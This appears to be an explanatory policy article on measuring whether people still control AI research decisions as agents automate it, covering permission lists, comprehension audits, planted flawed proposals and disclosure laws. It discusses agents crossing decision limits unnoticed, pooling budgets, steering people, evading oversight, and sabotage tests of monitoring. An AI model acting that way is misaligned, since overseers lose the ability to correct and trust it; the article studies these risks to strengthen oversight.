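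A low share of work done by AI can also be misleading. Engineers could write all their code by hand and still get every idea for an experiment from a model. Automation levels better measure whether people decide, but they don't distinguish careful approval from careless approval.

### What agents may do without asking

The rules on what agents may do are the easiest thing to record, because companies that use agents already have to set them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including a permission list. For each significant action, such as changing production code or starting a training run, the company would write down how much human approval an agent needs. If agents can take many serious actions without approval, people probably decide less. But a strict list shows only who has formal authority, since managers may grant exceptions freely or approve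 requests without reading them.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions that agents may never make, such as starting large training runs, approving releases and choosing which version of a model to build on next. A short list would be worrying, but a very long one could also be a problem, because a chief scientist who had to approve every sizeable experiment might soon approve them without reading the proposals, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

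Companies would also describe any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people. If a company reported none, its agents might have respected the limits, or they might have crossed one without anyone noticing.

Another of their measures is how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without asking a person. An agent with no budget has to persuade a person to try its idea, while an agent with a large one can try the idea first and present the results. A high figure means that agents have more room to set research directions, although they might spend the whole budget repeating experiments that people designed. A low figure per agent can be misleading because agents can pool their budgets. If 30,000 agents could each spend $100 a day without asking, they could jointly spend $3 million a day. Even agents with no budget can influence research directions through their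 recommendations.

### How people reached a decision

Chan and colleagues suggest surveying the people involved each time a company makes a high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams, because agents' permissions don't show what happened in practice. Respondents would say whether AI had generated the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted without much change. They would also rate how crucial AI had been and describe how they oversaw it. The company could attach the survey to the form that people already sign for such decisions.

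Heavy AI involvement can increase or reduce human control, depending on what the AI did. People may have had more control because AI flagged a risk that changed their decision, but they may have had much less if AI generated all the options, even if they argued about the choice for a week.

Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. They might also not know how large it was, like many of the analysts in Anthropic's farm experiment. The survey should therefore work better for factual questions, such as who wrote the list of options, than for questions about influence. A company could also check the factual answers against its agents' logs.

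Software could also record how long researchers spend directing agents, reviewing their output and doing research themselves. More time on review suggests more oversight, but only if the agents' output stays the same. If a researcher increases her review time from four hours a week to eight while her agents produce five times as much, she spends 60% less time on each piece. The software also can't measure whether she is concentrating, and it misses any thinking she does away from her computer.

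Pistillo and colleagues would also measure how long people take to respond when something goes wrong, from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, human review and a fix. Agents can keep making decisions until someone steps in. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people still reviewed only 50 a week, they would need about two years to review them all. A quick response is better evidence of control, unless people achieve it by closing cases unread or letting agents resolve them.

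If AI let a company manage with far fewer researchers, a handful of people could make its decisions. Chan and colleagues would therefore track the number and seniority of researchers in each team. Headcount is a rather poor guide, since it also depends on funding and may rise while AI makes each researcher more productive. Chan and colleagues also mention computing budgets as a possible sign of how researchers' performance varies, and the same data could show who controls the company's resources. If ten people controlled 90% of the computing power, that would be much stronger evidence of concentrated control than a smaller staff.

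### Explaining the work to an auditor

Someone can spend hours reviewing an agent's work without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that when models drive the research, people are becoming less able and less willing to make it truly their own. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, quotes him and proposes a direct test of whether people understand the work.

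An outside auditor who has had months to get to know the company picks one contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. The auditor studies the code, experiments and records without telling the team, then calls a meeting at short notice so that the team has little time to cram. Over perhaps 90 minutes, the team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions, and they must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

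To pass, the team needs at least one person who can adequately answer each question about the design, the behaviour of the software and the process behind it. For results and their analysis, somebody only has to show that they considered them properly. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the whole field understands this poorly. A minor gap leads to a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing it. The team fails if there is a single critical gap or a pattern of weak answers in an important area, and the company must then hold back any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

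Bodkin and colleagues see this consequence as the main advantage over automation metrics, which give companies no clear stopping point. They calculate that if a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. A clean record is limited evidence, because a company would have about a 5% chance of passing 17 random audits in a row even if 16% of its contributions would fail.

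A pass also shows only that people understood the work, and they may not have chosen it. A team could explain every detail of an experiment that an agent proposed and they accepted without considering alternatives. Auditors do ask about research decisions and trade-offs, so they could ask what else the team considered. A good answer would be much better evidence that the team made the choice. Team members can also pass by pooling their knowledge. Three people might each understand a third of a training method while nobody knows whether the parts fit together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would require one person who properly understands the whole.

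The audits are still only a proposal, and their grading standards need testing in practice. Bodkin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from open-source AI projects, where review rates have fallen mainly for the heaviest users of automation. They also found that by June 2026, the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for code with traceable AI use and to 46% for other code.

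These figures suggest that reviewers were paying much less attention to each line. But they may have been doing slightly more work overall and still falling behind. The typical regular contributor was submitting about 2.8 times as much code, which at 46% of the old comment rate would get about 1.3 times as many comments as before. This estimate is rough because the comment rate covers only the code that somebody reviewed. The paper sensibly treats such figures as a reason to audit a team more closely, not as proof that its members have stopped understanding their work.

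### Planting flawed proposals

Companies could also check how often people catch mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest taking random samples of AI-written code and analyses, recording whether a person reviewed each one, and later counting the defects. If the reviewed work were just as faulty as the rest, human review would seem to add little. But people may have reviewed the hardest cases, and the count would leave out any defects that nobody found.

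Planting flaws lets a tester measure the share that reviewers catch, because the tester knows how many there are. American airports test screeners this way by projecting fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray feeds. Under another metric from Chan and colleagues, a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a copy of its working environment and record how often the company's oversight systems caught the sabotage. Those oversight systems may consist largely of other models, so a high score might be poor evidence of how well people oversee the work. Pistillo and colleagues would test people more directly, by planting flawed proposals for decisions reserved for people and recording the share they reject.

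Suppose a company plants 40 flawed proposals in a year and its executives reject 30, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%, using the Wilson formula for a proportion:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of planted proposals the executives rejected (0.75), n is the number planted (40), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The executives might be missing anywhere from one in seven flawed proposals to two in five. To reduce the margin of error to about five percentage points, the company would need to plant nearly 290. Large training runs and releases are far too rare for that, so the test would work better for more frequent decisions, such as whether to scale up an experiment.

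A low score suggests that people are rubber-stamping proposals, but a high score is harder to interpret. An executive who rejected three-quarters of all proposals, good or bad, would also score 75%, so the company should report how many sound proposals she rejected. If she asked another agent to check each proposal, the score would mostly measure that agent's performance. A company that writes its own flawed proposals will be tempted to make the flaws obvious. The test also can't detect an agent steering people toward one of two good options.

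Reviewers who expect a test will probably do better than usual. An executive who knows that some of this month's proposals are fakes has good reason to read slowly and look for flaws. In an ordinary month, nearly every proposal may be sound, so close reading seldom seems worth the time. Suppose she catches 90% of flaws when she is alert and 50% when she isn't. If she is alert for half of the planted proposals, she will score 70%, though she catches only 50% of flaws in her ordinary work.

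Planting fake proposals at unpredictable times throughout the year would make the score more realistic. It might also keep the reviewer alert all the time, which would matter more than an accurate score. But someone would have to make sure nobody acted on the fakes she approved.

### Telling three situations apart

None of these measures can show on its own who decides. Together they could help distinguish companies where a broad range of staff decide, companies where a few leaders decide through obedient AI systems, and companies where models in effect decide. The table lists what one would expect to see in each situation, with an asterisk marking observations that fit more than one.

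| Evidence | Staff broadly decide | A few leaders decide through AI | Models decide in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Could be above 90%* | Could be above 90%* | Could be above 90%* |
| Signatures on releases | A person signs* | A person signs* | A person signs* |
| Planted flawed proposals | People in many teams reject most of them | Leaders reject most of those they care about, and other staff approve the rest | People approve most of them |
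| Agent's recommendation varied at random | Most choices stay the same | Choices that matter to the leaders stay the same | Most choices follow the recommendation |
| Objections from ordinary staff | Often change plans | Seldom change plans* | Seldom change plans* |
| Control of computing power | Many people control some of it | A few people control most of it | Agents spend most of it at their own discretion |
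| Comprehension audits | Teams can explain the work and the alternatives they rejected | Leaders can explain the aims, but few people can explain the work | Few people can explain either |

Code shares and signatures, the two kinds of evidence that companies can most easily provide, fit all three situations. Approval rates are ambiguous too, because a leader might approve nearly everything either because her agents know what she wants or because she has stopped judging their proposals. To find out which, the company could record her aims before the agents start work and check whether the proposals change when her aims do. If she decided that the next model should be better at chemistry but the research plan stayed the same, she would not be directing the research.

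A company could also belong in different columns for different decisions, so it would be better to report results for each kind of decision than as a company-wide average.

### What companies have to disclose

Companies could start using several of these measures now, but they have little legal obligation to publish the results. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require companies to disclose specifics about what they have delegated to agents.

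California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for handling certain high-risk situations. Chan and colleagues note that the framework must cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company might therefore describe how people approve agents' work, but the act doesn't require it to report who made particular decisions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety and security protocols and leaves much the same gap. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that policymakers clarify that such duties extend to delegation.

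In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published a report that recommends requiring companies to report automation levels, according to Pistillo and colleagues. It also recommends requiring them to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Automation levels would partly show who makes research choices, but not who authorizes a release. The computing figure would show how much research is done by agents, but not how much of it they may start without asking.

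Licensed outside organisations would also test companies' models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A regulator could then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, without competitors seeing it. But the recommendations aren't binding and need the legislature's approval. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

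The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so it doesn't legally require the companies to disclose anything about their decisions, though an auditor could choose to examine them.

Of the several federal bills pending, the FRONTIER Act would require published safety frameworks and give the commerce secretary emergency powers, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give such powers to the homeland security secretary. Pistillo and colleagues count both among the proposals that mostly don't address delegation. They point out that this omission could make emergency powers harder to use well, since a government might try to contain a dangerous model without knowing that agents were running the research around it. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence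 to write a reporting standard that covers review and decision-making.

Companies could reasonably keep some of the answers private. Chan and colleagues rate their survey of high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it could reveal strategy, and they suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide figures. Combined figures would be safer to publish, but they could hide one company where models had taken over the decisions. Companies might also understate automation to avoid government intervention, so someone independent should check their reports.

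Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, could check whether people still decide. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. An evaluator with this access could compare an agent's proposal with the final decision, ask the executive who approved it what would have made her refuse, and find out whether anyone had argued for an alternative. These checks would probably reveal more than any figure companies now publish.

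The evaluator would also need to be able to criticise the company without losing access to it. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The California report suggests the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose their auditors.
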